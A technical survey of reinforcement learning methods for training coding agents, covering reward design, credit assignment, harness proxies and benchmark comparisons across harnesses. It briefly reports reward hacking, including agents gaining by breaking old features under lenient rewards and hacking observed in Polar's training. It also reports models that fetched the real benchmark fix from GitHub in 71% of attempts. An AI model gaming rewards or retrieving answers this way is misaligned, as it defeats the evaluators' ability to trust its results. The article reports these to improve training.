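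This kind of filtering comes from mathematics. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The filter prevents empty updates, but the developer has already used compute to generate the rollouts it discards.

### Credit for partly finished work

A reward that distinguishes between degrees of failure can get a signal from a group with no complete success. Mehta and colleagues use

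$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

where *N*_F is the number of checks on the requested change, and *F*ⱼ is the result of check *j*, from 0 to 1. The sum divided by *N*_F is the share of the request that the agent has completed. The bold **1** equals 1 if all the existing behaviour still works and 0 otherwise. A rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 checks and breaks nothing gets 1 × 3/12 = 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests gets 0 × 12/12 = 0.

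Suppose that seven rollouts break no existing tests and satisfy 3, 6, 6, 6, 9, 9 and 9 of the 12 checks, while an eighth satisfies all 12 but breaks an existing test. A pass-or-fail reward would be zero for all eight. The reward used here has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantage is +1 for the three rollouts with nine checks, 0 for the three with six, −1 for the one with three, and −2 for the eighth, even though it built the complete feature.

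This rule is severe, but if the reward merely subtracted a little for each broken test, an agent could gain by breaking one old feature to complete two new ones. The rule doesn't apply to terminal tasks, which have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is just the share of checks satisfied. Partial credit also depends on how the tests are distributed across requirements. In one evaluation task with 20 requirements, the untrained model missed a single requirement and failed 16 of 137 tests. That one mistake would have lowered this reward by almost 12%, rather than the 5% it would lose if each requirement counted equally.

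Rewards based on the share of tests passed date from at least 2023, when researchers used them for short programs. Developers still disagree about them. Yang, Liu and colleagues kept a strict pass-or-fail reward for programming contests because they feared that partial credit would encourage reward hacking. Mehta and colleagues' model improved on all six benchmarks they tested, but they did only one training run, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the expert-written tasks.

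### Finding the steps that mattered

GRPO gives every step in a successful rollout the same positive advantage, so a pointless search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Over enough rollouts, the credit for useless steps should average out because they also occur in failures, but longer runs contain more of them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and argues that assigning credit in them is a different kind of problem from assigning it in mathematical reasoning. The remedies proposed so far mostly use information that the single final score leaves out.

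**Branching from saved states.** If an attempt goes wrong at step 80, repeating the first 79 steps is wasteful. In mathematics, returning to an earlier point only requires cutting off the text after it. An agent may also have edited files and installed packages, so its machine has to return to the same point as its text. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the conversation and the changes to the machine's disk after every turn. It forbids programs that keep running in the background, so it doesn't have to save the machine's memory.

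SPROUT builds each group of eight from two full attempts and three branches from each. If either full attempt succeeds, the model chooses a point in each, and the branches continue from there without help. If both fail, the same model, under a different prompt, reads the details of the failed tests, selects promising points and writes the next step for each branch. A filter rejects steps that mention hidden tests. The agent then continues alone. Training leaves the diagnosis out of the context, so the model learns to take the corrective step without seeing the diagnosis. When a branch from a failed attempt succeeds, the steps it inherited also get credit, once per set of branches.

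Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 tasks with SPROUT and, for comparison, with ordinary GRPO:

| | Untrained | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | | 3.77 hours | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT scores 13.9 points higher than GRPO on average, and each training step takes 39.5% less time because six of the eight rollouts start partway through. But ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so much of that gap reflects a poor baseline. Over half of it comes from Terminal-Bench, where GRPO lowered the model's score by ten points. On DeepSWE, SPROUT beats the untrained model by 3.5 points, or four tasks.

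The saved states may also matter less than the diagnosis. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of DeepSWE with SPROUT, against 42.5% with a single attempt. When Liu and colleagues removed the written next step and let the model continue from the chosen point, it solved 49.6%. When they hid the details of the failed tests and showed only pass or fail, it solved 53.1%. Ordinary GRPO never uses those details, so the training comparison reflects SPROUT's better information as well as its better use of computing.

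**Rewards for milestones.** A developer can also measure progress during the run. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, give the state of a repair a score, Φ, and reward each step by how much it changes that score. Φ has two parts:

$$\Phi = 0.05\,\Phi_{\text{files}} + 0.2\,\Phi_{\text{tests}}, \qquad \Phi_{\text{tests}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

Φ_files is the average exposure of the files relevant to the fix. A file counts as 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent reads its contents. In Φ_tests, *p* is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and *b* is the share of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. The agent never sees these results during the run.

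An edit that makes half of the target tests pass raises Φ_tests by 0.5 and earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it also breaks one of 100 existing tests, Φ_tests rises by only 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395, and the edit earns 0.079. Repairing the broken test later earns the other 0.021. Because only changes in Φ count, an agent gains nothing overall by breaking a feature and then repairing it, or by reading the same file twice. Earlier steps get a discounted share of later rewards, so the search that located the bug gets some credit for the fix. These amounts are small compared with the advantage from the final result, which ranges from −1 to 1.

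To test every edit without much delay, Cui and colleagues repeat each edit in a second copy of the environment and run the tests there while the agent continues. This added about two seconds to a rollout that spent more than five minutes generating text. Slow tests would be harder to run without delaying the rollout. In a related experiment on writing complete repositories, one round of testing took about five minutes, and the team needed four copies per rollout.

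A 9-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified before training, 58.2% after training with GRPO and 63.8% after training with SWE-MILE. On SWE-Bench Pro, the corresponding scores were 30.8%, 33.9% and 39.3%. The SWE-MILE model averaged 82 turns on Verified problems, compared with 80 before training and 114 with GRPO. When Cui and colleagues removed the milestone rewards but kept the rest of their method, the model scored 59.4% on Verified and 34.7% on Pro, so the milestones account for most of the advantage over GRPO. This is a cleaner comparison than SPROUT's, although the team reports the best of several checkpoints, which probably makes all the trained scores slightly too high. A practical drawback is that the developer needs to know the relevant files in advance, usually from the reference fix.

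*Self-Credit* (2026) avoids this requirement on search and research tasks by using the model's own judgement of which turns mattered. The model cites those turns when it summarises its earlier work during context compaction, and they get more credit if they are typical of successful rollouts.

**Feedback in words.** A binary reward carries at most one bit of information about a whole rollout, whereas a demonstration specifies every token but is expensive to produce. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* proposes written criticism as an intermediate option. Cursor uses a version of this to train Composer 2.5, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on with valid calls. One such mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final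 reward, so reinforcement learning alone would be slow to remove it.

Cursor therefore goes back to the faulty turn and inserts a hint into the context, in this case a reminder listing the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid replacement. Cursor uses this hinted model as a teacher and, for that turn only, trains the model without the hint to match the teacher's probabilities. The ordinary reward still applies to the complete rollout. In effect, this is distillation from a copy of the same model that has the hint in its context, much like SPROUT's corrective steps. Cursor says it used the method for behaviours from coding style to communication, but it does not compare Composer with and without the method.

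### What comes from mathematics and what is new

The published settings show how little the core of the method has changed and how much longer the rollouts have become.

| Training run | Tasks | Model size | Rollouts per task | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Mathematics | 7 billion | 64 | 1,024 |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | Software repair | 30 billion | 64 | 256,000 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Software and terminal | 1 trillion | 8 | 262,144 |
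| Liu and colleagues | Software repair | 27 billion | 8 | 128,000 |
| Cui and colleagues | Software repair | 9 billion | 16 | 256,000 |

The group-relative advantage and the filtering of tasks come from work on mathematics, and GSPO's developers first demonstrated their algorithm on mathematics and programming contests. The clipping comes from PPO, which is older. Even the remedies for credit assignment have precedents. *DeepSeekMath* tried rewarding each step of a solution, as scored by a trained model. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning had already branched from the middle of a solution, and SWE-MILE's use of changes in a score adapts a result from 1999.

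More of the novelty lies in the environment. A developer can copy, restore and test the machine holding a half-finished software repair at any moment, whereas a half-finished proof is only text, and judging it usually takes another model, which can be wrong. SPROUT and SWE-MILE depend on this difference, and neither would work without fast snapshots or spare sandboxes. The learning rule is old, but the new engineering around it provides information that earlier training on mathematics didn't have.

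Training without an agent loop can also improve an agent. Before the agent stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained the model to write a patch in a single reply, given the issue and the relevant code. Most of these tasks had no working environment, so another model judged the patches. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in single-reply repair, and from 49.8% to 50.8% in the OpenHands harness, where the model had to find the code and use tools itself. The one-point gain is only five problems in 500 and could be chance, but adding single-reply examples to agent trajectories in the supervised stage gave a similar gain, from 48.9% to 49.9%. Better code editing probably helps an agent a little, whatever the harness.

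The finished model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, so the later, much more resource-intensive agent stage had no visible benefit on this benchmark. The two figures may come from different test runs, however. Other evidence on how well the inherited method works by itself is mixed. Ordinary GRPO improved Cui and colleagues' model on both software benchmarks but made Liu and colleagues' model worse on two of three benchmarks. Mehta and colleagues used GSPO with none of the remedies for crediting single steps, and their model improved on all six benchmarks. These runs differ in model, tasks, reward and harness, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

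## Training through a working harness

Software for training agents used to require developers to write the agent's loop inside the training program, so the trainer also served as the harness. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names verl, AReaL and slime as packages that started out this way. The design keeps the records simple because every token passes through the trainer. Its weakness is that hardly anyone uses the finished model in that loop.

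### Why developers stopped rebuilding the loop

People run coding models in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, which have their own prompts, tools and rules for compacting context. A harness may also start subagents, which are extra agents that handle part of a job in a separate context. Developers of open models often wrote a simplified copy of such a harness for training. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a mismatch between training and deployment. For example, a model might train with a tool that replaces one passage of a file, then be deployed with one that expects a complete patch. Making a more faithful copy takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Xu and colleagues, who built Polar, note that a harness may use a different programming language from the trainer or be available only as a closed program.

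A company that makes both the model and the harness can avoid much of this. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) attributes part of the recent improvement in harnesses to OpenAI and Anthropic training models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use them. Hugging Face is an outside observer, and it was promoting OpenEnv, a shared interface meant to bring the same benefit to open models. The developers' statements are consistent with this but less specific. Anthropic calls some of its tool formats "trained-in", and Cursor's method for correcting calls to tools that don't exist implies that Composer practised with a particular set of tools.

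The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models from scratch, keeps research and production in a single code base so that reinforcement learning, evaluation and the finished product can share components. Poolside trained both Laguna models in stages of imitation, then in a final stage of reinforcement learning. The company credits the shared components for its speed. The smaller model took five weeks from the start of training to release.

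Everyone else needed a way to train with a harness they could not rewrite. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described an early solution, the first version of Microsoft's framework, which separated the agent from the trainer so that existing agents needed almost no changes. Polar requires no changes to the harness's code.

### What the proxy records

Every harness has to send requests to a model, and its settings normally include the address for those requests. Polar replaces that address with the address of a proxy, a program that records each request and passes it on to the model in training.

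The proxy first identifies which company's request format the harness uses, since Claude Code and Codex use different ones. It then translates the request into a common format and forwards it to the inference server, the program that runs the model, with an instruction to return the probability of each generated token. The proxy stores the exact tokens of the prompt and the reply, along with the probability of each reply token, and then translates the reply into the harness's format. If the harness is set to receive the reply in pieces, the proxy waits for the whole reply before splitting it up and sending it.

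When the harness finishes, Polar applies the agent's patch in a clean copy of the environment and runs the tests there to get the reward. It starts preparing this copy while the agent is still working, so a slow installation doesn't leave expensive hardware idle.

The proxy also lets the trainer pause a rollout. In Agent Lightning v1.0, generation and weight updates take turns on the same GPUs. When enough rollouts are ready, the proxy holds new requests until the update finishes, and the harness just gets a slower reply. He and colleagues report that this roughly doubled training speed compared with waiting for the slowest rollout in each batch. A paused rollout can contain replies from two versions of the model, which is another reason to record each token's probability when the model produces it.

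### Why decoding and re-encoding corrupts training

Harnesses work with text, while reinforcement learning works with tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from He and colleagues, the model generates the word "having" as two tokens, "h" and "aving". The harness receives the word as plain text and includes it in the next prompt, where the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) encodes it as "hav" and "ing". Training on the second version would reward or penalize tokens that the model never generated.

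The error can be large. Suppose the model had given "h" a probability of 0.001 at that point and "hav" a probability of 0.3. If the trainer paired the re-encoded token "hav" with the probability recorded for "h", GRPO's ratio *w* would start at 300 instead of 1. Clipping would remove the token from the update in a successful rollout, but in a failed one the objective takes the smaller of two negative numbers, so the ratio would stay unclipped and the token would count 300 times as much as it should.

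He and colleagues observed two other causes besides tokenization. One is the template that arranges a conversation into a single prompt, which can add or remove text. Qwen's template, for example, sometimes drops the marker that opens an earlier passage of reasoning. The other is the software that reads tool calls, which may repair a badly formatted call before passing it on. The history then contains a valid call where the model wrote an invalid one, so a trainer working from that history would have no record of the mistake.

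Polar avoids crediting the wrong tokens by copying the model's tokens directly from the inference server. It also builds the loss mask from this record.

### Joining separate requests into one trajectory

The proxy receives a rollout as a series of requests, and each prompt repeats most of the previous one. A run of 50 turns might produce 50 records, each containing the original instruction. Polar can train on each record separately, but the trainer then processes the same text repeatedly.

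The alternative, prefix merging, joins a request to an earlier one if the new prompt begins with the whole of the earlier prompt, token for token. This produces one long sequence:

$$z = p_1 \,\|\, a_1 \,\|\, u_1 \,\|\, a_2 \,\|\, u_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, a_K$$

Here *p*₁ is the first prompt, *a*ₘ is the model's *m*-th reply, *u*ₘ is what the harness added after it, such as the output of a command, and ‖ joins consecutive pieces. The model is trained only on the *a* parts.

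Context compaction breaks the chain because the next prompt contains a summary in place of the earlier text. Polar then starts a new sequence. A subagent has its own prompt, so it also gets its own sequence. A run with one compaction and one subagent would typically become three sequences, covering the main agent's work before the summary, its work after, and the subagent's work. Polar only compares prompts, so it works without information about how the harness writes summaries or assigns work.

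Xu and colleagues measured the saving over three training steps with the same model and hardware. Merging reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. Each update took slightly under ten seconds in both cases, so almost all the time saved came from having fewer updates. Merging also raised the share of time that the GPUs generating rollouts were busy from 20.4% to 87.7%, presumably because they spent less time waiting for the trainer.

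Merging may also introduce a small error. In the "having" example, the model wrote its second reply after a prompt containing "hav" and "ing", but a merged sequence that restores the original tokens has "h" and "aving" there. The trainer then evaluates the second reply in a context the model never had. Agent Lightning v1.0 avoids this by joining two requests only if the earlier reply also reappears token for token, and otherwise starting a new sequence. He and colleagues list Polar among the frameworks that do not substitute tokens, but its developers say it checks only that the prompts match and then copies the original reply into the merged sequence, so the same error seems possible. Neither paper measures how much this error matters.

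### When one rollout becomes several samples

The stricter rule in Agent Lightning v1.0 splits many rollouts into multiple training samples. In its developers' coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4. GRPO's formulas are written for one sample per rollout, so the trainer needs a rule for counting the samples from a split rollout.

He and colleagues give the example of two attempts at one task. The successful attempt, with a reward of 1, splits into three samples, while the failed attempt, with a reward of 0, stays whole. If the trainer counts attempts, the average reward is 0.5, so the success gets an advantage of +0.5 and the failure gets −0.5, before division by the standard deviation. If the trainer counts samples, the average is 0.75 and the advantages become +0.25 and −0.75, even though the outcomes of the attempts are the same.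 Polar and Agent Lightning v1.0 count attempts, whereas AReaL and slime count samples.

The pieces can also distort the loss when the trainer averages it over a batch. The table uses another example from He and colleagues, with three rollouts, and shows how much weight each gets if every token has the same loss.

| Rollout | Tokens in each sample | Average over samples | Average over tokens | Average over rollouts |
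|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 100 | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| B | 30, 30, 30 | 50% | 32% | 33% |
| C | 40 | 17% | 14% | 33% |

Averaging over samples gives rollout B half the total weight just because it broke into three samples. Averaging over tokens removes that problem, but He and colleagues found that it could make training unstable when a batch contained many long failures. They prefer to average over rollouts.

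The experimental support for these choices is modest. A model trained with advantages based on samples and a loss averaged over tokens reached 35.0% on validation tasks. Changing only the advantages to count rollouts, which seems right in theory, lowered the score to 33.1%. Changing the loss as well raised it to 38.2%. The gain from the first version to the last is about 13 tasks if the score comes from the 400 that the team set aside for testing.

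Polar's developers had a more serious problem with counting. They observed significant reward hacking when they trained on each request separately and gave each one its rollout's final reward. They attribute this to noisy credit, since a rollout's reward was counted once for every request, but they give no figures.

The mathematics in He and colleagues' paper doesn't quite support their description of training through a harness as fundamentally different from earlier agent training. Their formulation adds the harness's internal state to the files and programs that the model already could not see in full, so the harness becomes one more part of the environment. The learning rule is still GRPO. Training does differ in practice, because the trainer no longer controls the loop and has to reconstruct what happened from the requests the harness sends to the model.

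With the corrected counting, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The team used about 6,000 tasks from SWE-smith, after discarding more than 18,000 of its 59,136 because they had no problem statement. It disabled Git and blocked general internet access so the agent couldn't find the original source code. The harness, mini-SWE-agent, is deliberately minimal, so most of the split rollouts probably came from re-encoding rather than subagents or compaction. The result shows that the method works, but a large commercial harness would be a harder test.

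### The same small model in four harnesses

Xu and colleagues, who developed Polar, did test large commercial harnesses. They trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each in a different harness: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Qwen Code (the model family's own harness) and Pi, a coding agent with tools for running commands and for reading, editing and writing files. They used ordinary GRPO and trained each copy for one pass through the same 293 SWE-Gym tasks, with 16 attempts per task, or 4,688 attempts per copy. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

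| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Training reward, first ten steps | Training reward, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 | 61.6% | 76.2% |

The gain in Codex is 113 of the benchmark's 500 problems, far too many to be chance, but the gain in Qwen Code is three problems and could easily be chance.

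Xu and colleagues think that the model improved most in Codex because Codex was unfamiliar. Its tool formats, context handling and patch submission differ from those a Qwen model was trained on. The scores before training support this explanation, since the same weights solved over a third of the problems in Qwen Code but almost none in Codex. The model could already repair many of these bugs, so something else was causing it to fail in Codex. Even after training, its score in Codex was lower than the untrained model's score in Qwen Code or Pi. Training closed about three-quarters of the gap between Codex and Qwen Code, and it seems to have done so more by restoring access to an existing ability than by adding a new one.

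The results in Pi are harder to explain this way. The untrained model did about as well there as in Qwen Code, which suggests that it had little trouble with the tools, yet training raised its score by 6.2 points. Some of that gain may therefore come from better bug fixing or better use of a long run. The poor start in Codex could also have a cause other than unfamiliar tools. A four-billion-parameter model might struggle with the length or complexity of the harness's instructions, and training could have helped it follow them. Counting malformed tool calls and rejected edits before and after training would help separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report only the final scores and rewards.

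Training rewards rose much more than benchmark scores. In Claude Code, the training reward rose by 38 points and the benchmark score by fewer than five. Each copy saw each task in only one step, so it could not memorise solutions by returning to a task, but it could still have learned habits that suit the few projects in the training set. The comparison is also rough, because ten steps cover only 40 tasks, and the last 40 may have been easier than the first. Whatever the reason, a large rise in training reward in one harness is a poor guide to how much the model will improve on new problems.

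### Some harnesses are harder to learn

OpenForgeRL uses the same kind of proxy for everyday office tasks, such as reading email, searching a knowledge base or updating a help-desk ticket. Yu and colleagues started with a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. They fine-tuned it on 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, then trained it with GRPO on 343 tasks. Each task ran in one of four harnesses. One was a basic loop in which the model reasons and then calls a tool. The others were Codex, the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw, and ZeroClaw, a lighter version of OpenClaw. The table gives pass@1 on ClawEval, a benchmark of such office tasks.

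| Harness | Untrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 26.1% | 36.2% | 45.1% |
| ZeroClaw | 32.5% | 44.5% | 48.5% |
| OpenClaw | 11.4% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| Codex | 12.2% | 21.1% | 32.5% |

As in Polar's experiment, the model did badly in Codex at first and improved a lot. Reinforcement learning added more in Codex (11.4 points) than in any other harness. The model started at almost the same level in OpenClaw, but the two stages of training together added only 9.5 points there. Yu and colleagues conclude that simpler harnesses with better-matched tools are easier to learn, and they note that OpenClaw uses far longer prompts than the other harnesses.

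The comparison isn't entirely fair to the two complex harnesses. ClawEval has its own tools, and the basic loop and ZeroClaw can give the model direct access to them. Adding new tools to OpenClaw and Codex is difficult, so Yu and colleagues had another model write instruction files that explain how to call each tool from the command line. This workaround may account for some of the difficulty the model had in these harnesses. But it can't explain why the model learned so much more in Codex than in OpenClaw, since both used it.

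Yu and colleagues also compared 100 trajectories from before and after reinforcement learning. In ZeroClaw, the share of tool calls that went to the general command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the model used the tools designed for each service more. In Codex, the model more often read back what it had written to check it, and it more often used all the required services on tasks that needed several.

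Recovery from errors also improved, but it remained the weakest of the abilities Yu and colleagues measured. They define it as the share of rollouts with at least one failed command that still solve the task. Commands fail more often on hard tasks, so a low figure partly reflects task difficulty. The training method may also contribute. Yu and colleagues discard every rollout that ends in a timeout or a harness crash, since the model may not be at fault. An agent that gets stuck after an error and runs out of time therefore receives no penalty. Polar keeps the partial record of a rollout that times out, so a trainer could use it. Yu and colleagues suspect that better recovery will need data or training methods designed for it.

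### Separate adapters for separate harnesses

If a model needs practice in each harness, a developer could keep a separate version for each one, but storing and running many copies of a large model is expensive. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presents a cheaper option. The company froze the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and used reinforcement learning inside each harness to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. It made one adapter each for Pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent. *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, by FineEnvs, a group that publishes on Hugging Face's site, covers this kind of training with harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

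In Pi, the adapter raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 39% to 55% and cut average tokens per task from 2,900 to 1,500, according to passages quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026). Both changes are what one would expect if the model no longer had to find out by trial and error how its tools work. *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), adds that the SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 39.2% to 64.7% and that Hugging Face merged the three adapters into one that works across all three harnesses.

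A successful merger would suggest that the habits needed for the three harnesses don't conflict much. It is harder to separate skill with a particular harness from skill at the tasks, since each adapter learned both at once. In the SPROUT experiments, Liu and colleagues measured 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the same untrained model in their own setup, ten points above its starting score in Pi. More than half of the Pi adapter's 16-point gain could therefore come from correcting the model's initially poor performance in Pi. Running the Pi adapter in OpenCode, and the OpenCode adapter in Pi, would test this more directly.

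## Early results, and the same model in different harnesses

Part of the Pi adapter's gain may have come only from correcting a poor match between the model and the harness. Running an unchanged model in several harnesses shows how large such effects can be. Early SWE-bench results are hard to interpret because models and harnesses changed at the same time.

### SWE-bench before models were trained as agents

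When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of its issues, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page that tracks record scores. By March 2024 the record was 12.5%, set by GPT-4 Turbo in the harness that *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced. This harness gave the model commands designed for it, such as commands for searching a file and replacing a range of lines. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits *SWE-agent* with showing that an agent does better with such an interface than with a plain shell. But the interface can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-4 Turbo was also a stronger model than Claude 2.

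GPT-4o makes a better comparison because developers ran it in several harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench Verified as 23.2% in SWE-agent, 38.4% in AutoCodeRover-v2 and 38.8% in Agentless. GPT-4o therefore solved 78 more of the 500 problems in Agentless than in SWE-agent. Agentless takes the model through a fixed procedure instead of letting it choose each step, so GPT-4o may often have been able to write a fix but not to navigate the repository on its own. These figures are approximate, since Vals AI, a benchmarking company, measured 27.2% for GPT-4o in SWE-agent.

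The gap between harnesses narrowed with later models. The results below are from the public leaderboard, as reported in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each row compares a more elaborate harness with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the gain as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures.

| Harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain as share of failures |
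|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

A stronger model leaves fewer failures for a better harness to remove, so the gain in points would shrink even if the harness were just as useful. That explains most of the change in the "Tools" rows between the two Sonnet models. With SWE-agent and OpenHands, the share of failures removed also fell by almost half, which suggests that Claude 4 Sonnet depended on them less. But different teams submitted these results, and other settings may have differed.

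By September 2026 the minimal harness was enough for a nearly perfect score. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both in mini-SWE-agent. The team behind SWE-bench also uses mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard meant to compare models alone. Some scores on this benchmark may be too high, because the original fixes are public. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their first runs after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. With the network blocked, Claude Opus 5.5 still solved 93% to 95% of 391 problems, depending on the harness, though this set excluded the 45 hardest. The model may still have seen the fixes during pretraining.

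### The first openly documented trained agents

In 2025, several teams published details of how they had trained models for software repair. SWE-RL, which writes a patch in one pass, ran in the Agentless harness, so its score reflects Agentless's fixed procedure as well as the training. DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) is a 32-billion-parameter model trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning.

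The training run by Golubev and colleagues at the company Nebius is the easiest to break down, because they used one harness, modelled on SWE-agent, throughout and reported a score after every stage. They also tested on recent SWE-rebench tasks that were not in the training data.

| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
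| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, 65,000-token context | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, 131,000-token context | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

For the supervised stage, the team ran the model ten times on each task before training it, then trained it on the 6,548 successful runs, leaving out turns with badly formatted commands. This added 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the first stage of reinforcement learning added another 15. The last stage added 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on SWE-rebench. The model also had a longer context when the team tested it after this last stage.

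Training therefore added almost 28 points to Qwen's score in one harness, while switching harnesses changed GPT-4o's score by almost 16. Both effects were large in this period, but they were measured on different models. There is no reason to think they would simply add up, since Qwen partly learned how to format commands for its harness.

### Old models in current harnesses

To measure how much of the progress since 2023 came from models and how much from harnesses, researchers would need scores for an old and a new model, each in both an old and a new harness. They seem to be missing a standard benchmark score for an old model in a new harness, meaning a model from 2023 or 2024 in a current product such as Claude Code.

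Arize's *harnesses have an expiration date*, a company blog post, describes an informal test of one behaviour, with GPT-4o running in a miniature version of Claude Code's loop. This loop ends as soon as the model sends a message with no tool call, so the author expected problems, but mostly didn't find them.

Hu and colleagues come closer. They ran ten models on 300 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full product harness. One was the original DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, whose reinforcement learning had rewarded correct answers to closed problems, not long runs with tools. It scored barely higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and made only 8 tool calls per problem there, against 16. OpenCode helped the next few DeepSeek models more, but the latest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored almost the same in both harnesses, at 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest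 that weak models can't use a complex harness and strong ones hardly need it. But they turned off extended reasoning for every model, which probably hurt DeepSeek-R1 in particular.

The reverse test puts a new model in an old harness. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, and the number of tasks it solved, out of 45 hard ones, was within one of its usual result. They also cite a study that ran a fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant gain in performance, though token use nearly doubled.

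Most of the recent progress on software repair seems to come from the models rather than the harnesses. This doesn't show that training the models as agents was responsible. Newer models also have different pretraining, more data and often a different size, and changing the harness can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of agent training.

### Swapping the harness around a strong model

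In their main experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs of each model with nothing changed, a control that most other experiments lack. An agent that attempts a task twice often succeeds only once, so some difference between two runs is normal. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of problems. Changing the harness also changed 13%, whereas changing the model changed 26%. The files the agent edited were also about as similar after a change of harness as after a repeat.

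On a larger set of 445 problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the harnesses that send the most and the least text at each step, differed by 0.2 points on average over four models (90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2).

The repeats also show how easily a small study can mislead. In the first run on the 445 problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses, within 0.2 points. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode. If Liu and Han had done only the second run, that difference would have looked like a statistically significant effect. They calculate that a test with 445 problems would detect a real difference of 5 points about four times in five. With 45 problems, it would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time.

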